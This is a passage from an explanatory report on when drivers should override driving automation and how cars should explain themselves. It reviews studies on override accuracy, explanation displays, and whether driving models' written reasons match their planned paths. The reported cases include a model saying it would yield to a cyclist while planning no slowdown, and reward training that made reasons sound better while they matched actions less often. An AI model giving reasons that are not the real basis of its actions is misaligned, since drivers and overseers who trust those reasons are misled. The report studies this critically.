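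In the colorectal study, clinicians overrode 33% of the AI's errors and 3.3% of its correct answers, so an override was about ten times as likely when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong in 27% of cases, and 79% of the overrides were right. If a driving system made errors less often, drivers who were just as good at telling errors from correct actions would be right in a smaller share of their overrides.

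| How often the system is wrong | Share of overrides that would be needed |
|---|---|
| 27% of the time | 79% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1 time in 100,000 | about 0.01% |

Still, gentle overrides can be worthwhile even if most of them are needless. If drivers could tell the system's errors from its correct actions as well as the clinicians did, overriding it with gentle braking would be worthwhile at the 0.1% threshold if the system erred once in 1,000 times, but not if it erred once in 100,000.

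Rare events may also distort people's sense of when to rely on a system. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with AI advice. When the AI's training data contained too many cases of dengue, the rarest of the three, participants were less able to tell when to follow its advice. The AI's bias and the participants' tendency to overlook dengue's rarity reinforced each other. A system that brakes too readily for a rare hazard might affect drivers similarly, but an online study of imaginary patients is weak evidence for that.

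Another difference is that the clinicians had committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and many clung to it. A driver has made no such commitment, and the car carries on unless she acts. This may be why wrong overrides were the main problem in the clinics, while missed errors were the problem on the Volvo test track.

Drivers also get much less feedback than the trivia teams did, because drivers rarely learn whether an override was needed. The teams could see how often their AI teammates were right, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% as they gained practice. But drivers can slow down while they are unsure, whereas the clinicians had to settle on one answer.

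The laboratory percentages therefore do not apply to driving. But as in the laboratory, a driver who is less accurate than the system can probably improve on it only by recognising the particular cases in which it is wrong.

### Which overrides the evidence favours

The evidence best supports overriding the system to slow down early, either for a hazard in plain view or because the driver knows a specific fact that the system probably lacks. Slowing down early does little harm if it proves unnecessary, and it allows for the second or so after a takeover when the danger can keep growing.

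The Volvo crashes show why the driver should not wait to see whether the system reacts. If a stationary object is in her lane and the car has not begun to slow by the point where she would normally brake, she should brake. It also makes sense to switch the system off before a stretch of road it is known to handle badly, though the trivia contests support this only indirectly.

The evidence is much less favourable to sudden steering. The system may be tracking a motorcycle that the driver has not seen, and a swerve can cause a worse crash than the one she fears. Overriding the system to accelerate has the same weakness, and wrongly accelerating is likely to do more harm than wrongly slowing down.

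There is little direct evidence on how often a driver's vague unease is justified. None of these studies measured this for cases where a pedestrian's behaviour worried the driver but the system carried on. The successful takeovers at hidden driveways in Phoenix suggest that trained operators can sometimes anticipate such hazards, but these successes do not show how often the operators worried needlessly.

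Researchers could measure how well drivers decide when to intervene by studying overrides in customers' cars as Waymo did in its test fleet. For each override, they would need to know what the driver saw, why she acted and what the system was about to do, then simulate what would have happened if she had not intervened. They would also need a random sample of moments when drivers did nothing, to count missed errors that didn't lead to a crash. With enough cases from junctions where a parked vehicle hides the side road, they could estimate the system's error rate there and how many times more likely drivers are to feel uneasy when the system is about to make an error than when it isn't (the likelihood ratio).

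Crash records alone are not enough to measure how well drivers catch the system's errors and leave its correct actions alone. The NTSB found that NHTSA's database of Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete. It recommended that event data recorders in new cars with Level 2 systems record whether the system was available, what alerts the driver received and what faults occurred. That would help investigators explain crashes like those on the motorways in Florida and Arizona. But these recorders store information about crashes, so most needless overrides would still go uncounted.

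## What experiments show about giving drivers reasons and uncertainty

A driver might more easily tell when the system is right or wrong if the car gave reasons for its actions or showed how confident the software was. At the junction, a driver who can see that a van is blocking the view would recognize the message "side road clear" as a mistake. But extra information could also raise or lower her trust in the system regardless of whether it is right.

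### Better judgment or more suspicion

To separate these effects, researchers have to observe drivers both when the system is right and when it is wrong. Suppose they test two displays and get the following invented results.

| | Errors that drivers override | Correct actions that drivers override | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| Display A | 60% | 22% | 1.03 |
| Display B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

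Display A makes drivers more suspicious of everything the system does, while Display B helps them pick out its errors. If the system always failed during the experiment, the two displays would look equally good. If it never failed, Display A would look harmful and Display B useless.

The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell two kinds of case apart:

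d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of the system's errors that drivers override, *F* is the share of its correct actions that they override, and z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If drivers override the same share of each, d′ is zero. Display A leaves d′ unchanged and Display B raises it.

A display that only makes drivers more suspicious can still be worth having. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 actions, Display A causes about 600 needless overrides for each extra error drivers catch. Under the override rule, that is acceptable for gentle braking, which in the earlier example caused a thousandth of the loss it might prevent, but not for hard braking with a car close behind, which caused a twentieth.

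Many experiments measure something easier, such as how much drivers say they trust the car, how comfortable they feel or how fast they take over. None of these can replace *H* and *F*. A fast takeover, for instance, is useful only if the driver needed to take over.

### Telling drivers what the car is doing and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically for hazards such as a jaywalker. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

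Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.81 times. Those who also heard why did so least often, an average of 1.06 times, but they felt worst about the drive. Hearing the reason made students rate the car more highly on a scale that included "intelligent" and "reliable". Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which was still their job.

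That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, and only this one differed significantly between the groups. They also don't describe the car ever braking without cause. The experiment therefore shows that a message can affect how people drive and feel, but not whether a reason helps them recognise a braking error.

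*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) tested wrong explanations. In the study, 232 people watched online videos of simulated drives in which the car always drove correctly. Each person saw every drive three times, in random order, with a different explanation each time. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version wrongly gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third also gave the wrong action, "Merging right".

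| Average response | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car and not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The viewers lost confidence in the car's driving even though the driving was identical. Their confidence fell by about another 0.45 points when the stated action would have caused an accident if the car had taken it.

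This reaction may be reasonable. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may predict the person's next move badly, so a wrong word in its explanation is some evidence of risk at the next crossing. But if separate software writes the explanations, an error in one may have little to do with how the car drives. In that case, viewers who preferred to take control would be overriding a system that drives as well as before.

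The viewers' average age was 24. They could not take control, so the last row of the table records a stated preference. Seeing the same drive three times may also have drawn their attention to the explanations. Still, the drop was consistent across driving scenes. Adding explanations to a good system could therefore cause needless overrides if the explanations are often wrong.

### When the information is unreliable

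Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, measured how drivers behaved when given inaccurate information. Thirty people sat in a simulator that imitated a Level 3 car while a small humanoid robot talked to them, for example asking them to take over at roadworks or in fog. Everything the robot said was accurate for 15 of them, but only 67% of it was for the other 15.

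When the system asked them to take over, drivers with the accurate robot did so in 1.54 seconds on average, and those with the inaccurate robot in 2.45 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 13 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. The drivers with the inaccurate robot may have been checking the road for themselves, which would be sensible after hearing several false statements, but the system had reached its limits and needed them to take over.

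Each driver also tried two ways of receiving explanations. On the first drive, the robot said what was happening and why without being asked. On the second, it said only what was happening unless the driver asked for more. Takeover time did not differ significantly between the two drives. On the second drive but not the first, drivers obeyed the inaccurate robot's requests less often than the accurate one's, though they refused only nine of 240 requests overall.

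Nine of the 30 drivers in Taylor and colleagues' study never asked for more information, so a car that gives explanations only on request may leave many drivers without them. The two arrangements are hard to compare because everyone had the full explanations first, and practice or boredom could have affected the second drive. The study also had no group that drove without explanations, so its results can't show whether giving them was better than giving none.

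In a 1996 experiment by Entin and Entin, people used an automated aid to recognise targets. More information about the aid led to the best performance when the aid was reliable and the worst when it was not. This is a reason to worry about explanations in a car, which could encourage a driver to follow the system when she ought to stop it.

### Showing the limits of cruise control

The best evidence that information can improve drivers' judgment comes from an older experiment that gave drivers no reasons. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006), 24 people followed another car in a simulator. On two of their four drives, they could use adaptive cruise control, which kept a gap of 1.5 seconds but could apply only about a third of the car's braking power. In heavy traffic, the car ahead often braked harder than the cruise control could. In heavy rain,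 the sensors sometimes lost the car ahead, and the cruise control then accelerated.

One group of drivers had a small screen that showed a yellow shape:

1. The shape moved down the screen as the gap to the car ahead shrank.
2. It grew taller as the time to collision fell and wider as the difference in speed grew.
3. It was a triangle, like a give-way sign, when the driver's car was catching up or keeping pace, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away.
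4. Fixed dashed lines marked the point at which the cruise control ran out of braking power.
5. In rain the colour faded, and the shape froze whenever the sensors lost the car ahead.

In traffic, drivers with the screen braked sooner and more often when the cruise control reached its limit. They had no collisions, while the drivers without the screen had five. When the cruise control could handle the traffic, both groups used it about two thirds of the time. Like Display B, the screen therefore seems to have prompted drivers to step in when the cruise control was failing, without discouraging them from using it otherwise.

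In rain, the screen had no significant effect on braking, probably because drivers in both groups could see the rain and so already tended to leave the cruise control off.

Some details weaken the result in traffic. One or two drivers could have had all five collisions. Seppelt and Lee also sorted the drivers' interventions by how safe the situation was when they acted. In traffic, drivers with the screen made 16 safe interventions, compared with six by drivers without it, but they also made slightly more unsafe ones, 35 compared with 31. The screen evidently led to more early interventions but no fewer late ones.

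The screen also helped people keep a steadier gap when driving manually, so part of its benefit may have come from showing the distance to the car ahead more clearly, rather than from helping drivers understand the cruise control. It would still be just as useful on a motorway, but a shape that represents the car ahead would not help with a cyclist hidden behind a van.

The failures were also very frequent. In heavy traffic the cruise control could exceed its limits about once every 16 seconds, so drivers had constant practice linking the shape to the danger. A driver whose system fails once a year would not get that practice. Both groups also used the cruise control less after the worst of the traffic or rain than before it, even when its failures were no more severe. That may have been reasonable, since by then they had seen how badly it could fail.

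### Showing how uncertain the system is

A car can also display the software's estimate of how well it is performing. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues showed this estimate as seven bars on the instrument panel. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reports that drivers who saw the bars took control sooner and said they trusted the automation less, yet were able to spend longer on tasks other than driving. They gave the road less of their attention, perhaps because they expected the bars to show them when to look up.

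In another experiment, by contrast, drivers who saw a simple symbol with human features when the system was uncertain trusted the system more than drivers who did not see it. They also knew more about how the system could fail, and had more time left before a collision when it did. A driver can reasonably trust a system more if it shows when it is uncertain, because the absence of a warning then gives the driver some information.

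Drivers responded better to failures in both experiments, but the trust they reported fell in one and rose in the other. A carmaker that judged its display by whether customers said they trusted the car could therefore reject a useful display, or keep adjusting it until it was reassuring but no longer useful.

Uncertainty displays also have drawbacks. *Automation Transparency* reports that drivers in a simulator matched their trust and behaviour to several levels of displayed uncertainty, but that the display increased their workload. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving*, points out that drivers have to look directly at such displays, so they are likely to miss a change while doing something else. Seppelt and Lee avoided this problem by giving drivers a spoken task about restaurants, which left the drivers' eyes free. A driver reading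 messages on her phone would probably not notice a yellow shape turning grey.

How much a display adds to a driver's workload depends on what it shows. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* reports one experiment in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, whereas showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load. In another experiment it reports, overlaying markers on the driver's view of the road to show what the system had recognised improved awareness without changing trust or load. At the junction, such markers might show her that the system had detected the man on the pavement, but not how it had interpreted his turned head.

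Taylor and colleagues cite *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that drivers lose less trust in an unreliable system when it is transparent. This helps if the driver learns that a failure had a particular cause, such as low sun, and distrusts the system only in that condition, but it is dangerous if a fluent explanation reassures her about a fault that will happen again.

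### What drivers learn before they set off

A maker can also influence trust before the journey begins, through its manual, sales staff or advertising. In one simulator experiment, 40 people took a 17-minute motorway drive in a Level 3 car after receiving an introduction designed either to raise or lower their trust. Those with the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and more at another task. They also took about 1.15 seconds longer on average to take over when they had to avoid an obstacle. A car at 120 km/h covers 38 metres in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

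Both introductions described the same car, so the difference in crashes came from what people expected of it. This is a strong reason for makers not to oversell a system. It is weaker evidence that cautious introductions improve drivers' judgment, because taking over was optional in the experiment's only other situations. A cautious introduction may work like Display A and make drivers warier of everything.

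This result seems to conflict with the Volvo experiments, in which some drivers crashed even though their training had warned them that the car would miss some objects. Perhaps a warning loses its effect as the car drives smoothly, which it did for half an hour in those experiments and might do for months after someone buys it. If so, makers would need to repeat the warning when it applies, for instance as the car approaches a kind of junction that the system handles badly.

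The Volvo employees drove a real car on a test track, but the experiments on explanations and displays described so far used simulators or videos, where drivers know that nobody will get hurt. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper about interfaces for failures that the car does not signal, cites a study that evaluated explanations on the road.

### Explanations of right and wrong advice in other tasks

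Experiments on other tasks more often compare how people respond to correct and incorrect advice. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that an explanation can raise people's confidence without improving their decisions. They gave 27 people difficult visual puzzles, then showed them an AI's answer, followed by an explanation of it. People got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after also seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

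In another of their experiments, 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right about six of each person's questions. Some people saw only its answer, and others also saw an explanation or the AI's estimated probability for each option.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
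|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by an AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanations helped people accept more of its right answers and correct more of its wrong ones, as Display B does. Only the group that saw the explanations did better than the AI alone, which scored 60%, and they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

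Cohen and colleagues also ran a version with 100 people and the visual puzzles. People who saw the AI's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but explanations showed no sign of the advantage they had in the logic questions.

The difference may come from how easily people can check an explanation. An explanation of a logic question is an argument, so a careful reader can find a faulty step in it. A driver can check "Obstacle ahead" by looking through the windscreen, but she cannot check "no cyclist behind the van". She also has at most three seconds, whereas people answering a logic question have time to reread the explanation.

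A newer experiment, also not about driving, is less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people with explanations correctly overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The improvement therefore came from people accepting more right advice, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against reading it as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

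With that kind of improvement, a driver would make fewer needless overrides but miss about as many of the system's errors as before. This would help a driver who keeps braking for shadows, but not one who trusts her car too much.

### Errors the system makes with confidence

However well the screen is designed, probabilities and uncertainty displays can warn a driver about an error only if the software registers uncertainty. If the system has never learned that a van can hide a cyclist, the display will show high confidence at a junction where a van is hiding one, just when the driver most needs a warning.

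Suppose a system errs at one junction in 10,000. Its display shows low confidence at half of the junctions where it errs and at 1% of those it handles correctly. When the display shows low confidence, the chance of an error is about 1 in 200, which is enough to justify gentle braking. When it shows high confidence, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. High confidence therefore only halves the original risk, and half of all errors occur while the display is showing it. A driver who treats high confidence as an all-clear will miss those errors, including some that she might have caught without the display.

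People may not make full use of information about uncertainty, even when it is useful. Cohen and colleagues calculated how often a simple rule would have made the right final choice in the larger puzzle experiment. The rule accepted the AI's most probable answer when its probability was far enough above the next answer's, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves.

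The rule did better because it accepted more of the AI's right answers (95.0% compared with 75.8%), though it corrected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (31.2% compared with 37.5%). That is a good trade in a puzzle, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but a bad one on a road, where a missed error can kill. A carmaker would have to set its rule more cautiously, so that the car slowed down whenever the software's confidence dropped, without waiting for the driver to notice a display. This would not catch the system's confident errors. For those, the driver needs other evidence, such as her own view of the van or what she knows about the school.

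## What a car should show its driver, and whether its stated reasons are the real ones

A message such as "Slowing for a pedestrian" is a faithful explanation if the car slowed because of the pedestrian and would otherwise have kept its speed. If a pedestrian is there but the software slowed for the car in front, the message is accurate about the road but unfaithful. In the driving experiments described so far, researchers wrote the messages. Newer driving software writes its own, and researchers have begun to test whether those messages are faithful.

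### How a driving model writes a reason

Engineers call these programs vision-language-action models, because they take in camera images and produce both text and a planned path. The British company Wayve released an early research model, LINGO-1, in 2023, and told Fortune (2023) that it wanted to explain to users how its AI was "thinking". LINGO-1 only commented on the driving, but its successor, LINGO-2, also plans the path. In a 2024 announcement in Automotive World, Wayve described LINGO-2 as the first such model tested on public roads.

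The chipmaker NVIDIA describes a later model in detail in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025):

1. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, for example that the car should stop because a pedestrian is on the crossing.
3. A second network, the "action expert", plans the car's path for about the next six seconds.

All this takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason. The path need not follow from the reason, even though the system writes the reason first. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can draw on everything the first network has stored about the images and the car's motion, as well as the text. It could therefore plan a path while making little use of the text.

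NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate recorded drives paired with written reasons. Human annotators or other AI models wrote those reasons after viewing the recordings, so even the training examples contain an outsider's view of why the driver acted. After this training, the model's stated reasons sometimes didn't match its planned path. In one case, the text described the car stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but the planned path kept it stopped.

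NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Another AI model gave one score by grading each stated reason against a reference. For a second score, software classified the planned path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and gave one point if the text described the same speed and steering decisions.

| Training | Grade for the reason (0 to 5) | Agreement between reason and path |
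|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Added reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Added rewards for good reasons and for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

These results come from a small version of the model. In the second row, the reasons became much better but matched the path less well, so a carmaker cannot judge explanations by how sensible they sound. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to link language and action differently, by training *SimLingo*, a model developed partly at Wayve, to follow instructions.

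### Whether changing the words changes the path

Even if a model's stated reasons always matched its driving, that would not prove they were the real ones. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a model could plan its path by some other process and still write text that fits it, just as a passenger can accurately describe a driver's actions without influencing them.

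A model may still drive better if it writes out its reasons. In difficult scenes, NVIDIA's model planned paths with about 12% less error than a version trained without reasons. But Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of the model on 200 scenes and found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the stated reason stayed the same or got worse.

To find out whether a model's planned path depends on its stated reason, researchers have to change the reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same, replaced the model's reason with an altered one, and measured how far the planned path moved. In one example, they changed a reason for moving left around a truck into one for moving right. They subtracted the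 effect of rewording the reason without changing its meaning, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

In Alpamayo-1.5, a newer version of NVIDIA's model, rewriting the decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. That is 19% of the camera effect, the largest share for any change of meaning in the four models. In two of the other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reason or replacing it with meaningless filler had about five times as much effect as changing its meaning.

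If altering the text has only a small effect, that does not by itself show that the original reason was false. When the altered text calls for a move to the right but the cameras show a truck there, a good model should rely on the cameras. In that case, though, the text does not determine where the car goes, and a driver should not assume it does.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unaltered reasons matched the path. For scenes where the text gave a manoeuvre to the left or right, they noted which side the path ended on.

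| Model and set of scenes | Scenes with a stated side | Path ended on that side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

For the two Alpamayo models, the words "left" and "right" predicted the side on which the path ended about as well as a coin toss would have. The measure is crude, because a car that moves slightly to the right on a road that bends left may still end up on the left. But bends alone are unlikely to explain why Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths typically ended within a centimetre of each other.

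AutoVLA's text matched its path about nine times in ten, but changing the meaning of the text barely changed the path. A driver could use such text to predict which way the car will go, but not to learn why the car chose that path.

Manalu and colleagues then erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason. The model's new text no longer mentioned the object, so the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new text.

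Other studies find similar gaps. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), models correctly identified a red light and the need to wait, but planned to swerve sideways after researchers slightly altered the motion data the models received as text. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Chembu, Rao and colleagues asked 13 models which objects affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to accuracy in planning paths, though there were too few models to rule out a moderate link.

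A driver would most want a reliable explanation when facing a rare hazard. Foutter and colleagues used AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. The model Alpamayo-1.5 responded properly in both its text and its path only 4.6% of the time. A model the researchers had trained for consistency did so 7.6% of the time, but the difference is only about two scenes. The models had never trained on artificial images, so these figures do not measure how often a car would fail on the road.

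Training for consistency had a clearer effect in ordinary scenes. With training for path accuracy alone, 43% of outputs were consistent throughout, from the description of the scene to the path. Training for consistency raised that share to 61%, but it also increased the average path error by about 4%.

### When a reason is worse than silence

In one of the altered scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 output a message that the car would yield to a cyclist, but planned a path in which the car steered without slowing. A driver who read that message might wait for the car to brake, and at 50 km/h each second she waits takes her 14 metres closer to the cyclist. With a blank screen, she would have only the car's steady speed to go by, and more reason to brake.

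A stated reason can also falsely reassure the driver. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the risk at the junction is 1 in 500 and gentle braking is worthwhile above 1 in 1,000, so she should slow down. The screen then shows "Side road clear". If the software shows this message equally often whether or not the road is clear, it is no evidence that the road is clear, and she should still slow down. But if she believes that the system has checked the side road and that this cuts the risk by a factor of ten, she will estimate the risk at 1 in 5,000 and won't slow down.

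The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that fluent wording may make this mistake more likely. But none of the tests of faithfulness involved drivers, so the claim that giving drivers unfaithful reasons misleads them more than giving them none remains an untested argument.

A car's stated reason may contain useful information even if it isn't the real one. If the explanation mentions a man on the pavement, the software has probably detected him, whether or not he affected its plan. An outline around him would give the driver that information faster.

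### What the driver needs to know

The driver mainly needs to know whether the system has the evidence that worries her. Suppose she has seen a man the car might hit. If the system has also detected him and used that evidence well, her sighting adds little information, but she has a strong reason to slow down if the system has missed him. She can't distinguish these cases from the message "Proceeding, road clear".

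NVIDIA's 2026 model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can draw boxes around the objects its answers refer to, which NVIDIA says lets reviewers check what those objects are. A box shows that the software has located the man, but not that it has interpreted his turned head correctly or that the planned path allows for him. A carmaker could test whether the path allows for him by erasing him from recordings, as Manalu and colleagues did with other objects, but the driver has to rely on the carmaker to have run that test.

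Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, argue that a detailed picture of what the car has detected builds trust, but makes it hard for the driver to work out what the car has missed. It also draws her eyes from the road, so they consider it better suited to Levels 3 and 4 than to Level 2. Their argument is based on design principles. The earlier experiment suggests that placing markers on the driver's view of the road avoids some of the distraction.

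At the junction, the most important area is the part of the side road hidden by the van, which neither the driver nor the car can see. The display could shade this area, so the driver would know that something might be there even if the display shows nothing. No experiment described here has tested such shading.

A display that marked every object would make a person hard to pick out among parked cars. Chembu and colleagues offer a useful way to choose what to show. They separate objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from those that soon could, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, and those that are merely visible. The display could leave out the last group, but a parked vehicle that looks irrelevant may be hiding a cyclist, and the models' scores suggest that software would sometimes leave out the wrong objects.

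The driver also needs to know whether the car is inside its operational design domain. Carsten and Martens argue that a system suited only to certain roads should detect which road it is on and not switch on elsewhere, since many drivers will not know what the manual says. At Levels 3 and 4, they say the car should warn the driver before it reaches a limit, give the reason and count down to the takeover. "Motorway ends in 2 km" is a good reason to give, because it comes from a map and the driver can check it against the road signs.

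The experiments described earlier support telling the driver when the system is unsure, though they also found that drivers may miss a change on a screen. Carsten and Martens doubt the value of a "health bar" showing how reliable the system is, because it cannot predict a failure a moment later. They note that cars often indicate they have detected the lane markings and still drive out of the lane. A signal that appears only when confidence is low would avoid presenting high confidence as a sign of safety.

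Finally, the driver needs to know what the car will do next. The display should take this from the planned path and speed that control the car, not from the model's written reason. It would then show the current plan accurately, though that plan can change within a fraction of a second. The software could also compare each written reason with the plan, as NVIDIA did in training, and withhold any that did not match. This would remove contradictions, but a reason that matches the plan may still not be why the model chose it.

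### Matching the message to the time available

Reading a short sentence and looking up again might take about two seconds, and at 110 km/h a car covers about 61 metres in that time. At the junction, the driver has three seconds to start braking once her doubts begin, so reading for two of them would leave her only one.

Carsten and Martens recommend displays that let people respond by habit or by a simple rule, without reasoning. Explanations therefore belong before or after the trip, or during decisions that leave the driver time to read them. For example, if a lane is closed 800 metres ahead, a driver at 110 km/h has 26 seconds to read "Moving left, lane closed ahead" and look for the sign. In an emergency, the car should use only a sound, a light or a push from the pedal.

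The junction could then have the following sequence.

| When | What the car shows or does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | It warns that parked vehicles can hide people from its sensors, and offers a lower speed near the school | A simulator experiment on how introductions affect drivers supports the warning; the speed setting rests on argument |
| 300 metres away (22 seconds) | A symbol and a soft tone mark a junction that needs close supervision | Argument |
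| 150 metres away (11 seconds) | It shades the hidden part of the side road and shows the planned speed, 50 km/h | Argument |
| 60 metres away (4 seconds) | It outlines the man on the windscreen, without text | An experiment on markers for recognised objects, though not at hidden junctions |
| A cyclist appears | It brakes and sounds a tone | Crash data support emergency braking; the tone rests on argument |
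| After the trip | It replays the scene and gives its reasons | Argument |

The display at 150 metres matters most. A driver who sees a planned speed of 50 km/h beside a hidden side road has more than nine seconds to start braking, instead of three. She can also see, without an explanation, that the car is not set to slow down. But a carmaker that can shade the hidden area on the display can also program the car to slow down for it, which would protect a driver who was not looking.

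After the trip, there is time to test a stated reason. The software could rerun the recording with the man erased and report whether the car would have behaved differently. This would be a more reliable guide to what the car's path depended on than a sentence written while driving. The erasing would need care, because an edited image can still contain traces of the missing object. Manalu and colleagues discarded scenes in which, for example, the glow of a car's tail lights remained after they removed the car.

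The method can also miss a real cause. If two pedestrians are crossing and either would be enough to make the car slow, it will still slow when only one is erased. The software would have to erase each one separately and both together to show that the car slowed for them.

### Telling the system what it lacks

The driver knows when the school lets out, and a display showing that the system lacks this information is more useful if she can supply it. The simplest way is a control that makes the car more cautious without the software having to interpret her reason. She could press a button to slow the car now, or save a lower speed for this junction at half past three.

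A driver might also give the car information in words. NVIDIA designed Alpamayo-R1 to accept written commands as well as images, and Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo to act on instructions. But the car might answer "Watching for children" and then drive as before. Manalu and colleagues' tests suggest this risk, because altering the model's reasons had little effect on its driving, though they changed the model's own text and not a driver's instructions. *More Than Meets the Eye?* shows the opposite danger, that a small error in text given to the model can make the car swerve. A maker should therefore test whether spoken information changes the path in the right way before inviting drivers to rely on it. Until then, the car should confirm an instruction by showing the new planned speed.

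Carsten and Martens think a system should accept input from the driver but perhaps ignore it when that would be safer. A reasonable rule would be to immediately accept a request to slow down, unless a vehicle is close behind, but to check a request to speed up against the sensors first, since wrongly speeding up is usually worse than wrongly slowing down. These proposals are based on argument. Talking to the car also takes attention, so the driver should make any spoken report well before a junction.

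### The costs, and what cars show now

Drivers may stop noticing a signal that rarely matters. Suppose a driver passes four hidden side roads a day, and someone comes out into her path at one in 10,000 of them. She will see the shading about 1,460 times a year, and it will matter about once in seven years. The tone at 300 metres would become tiresome even sooner, so the car should reserve it for junctions that its maker knows the system handles badly. At other junctions, shading and a lower speed would be better than another warning.

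Carsten and Martens reviewed the displays of several Level 2 cars on sale in the late 2010s. In the Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class, a small steering-wheel symbol turned grey when the steering system was on but not working properly. A driver watching the road, as she should, would notice the change only by chance unless the car also made a sound. Tesla's display showed much more, including lane markings and surrounding vehicles.

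Cars still use both kinds of display. General Motors puts a coloured light bar on the steering wheel to show whether its hands-free system is steering, and Tesla's screen shows nearby road users and the car's planned path. The light bar is quick to read but gives the driver no information about the van or the side road. Tesla's screen is closer to what she needs, because she can check the planned path and whether the man appears in the picture. But she has to look away from the road to do so, and the screen cannot show her what the system has missed.

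UN rules for Level 2 cars do not close this gap. If a car cannot detect that it is passing one of its limits, the rules let it carry on without showing the driver anything. Written reasons are so far mainly a tool for engineers. NVIDIA (2026) promotes its Alpamayo models as able to "explain decisions, earn trust", but the uses it describes for the text are mostly in development, such as diagnosing failures and labelling recordings. Engineers can compare thousands of reasons with the corresponding paths, but a driver approaching the junction sees one reason and has no time to check it.
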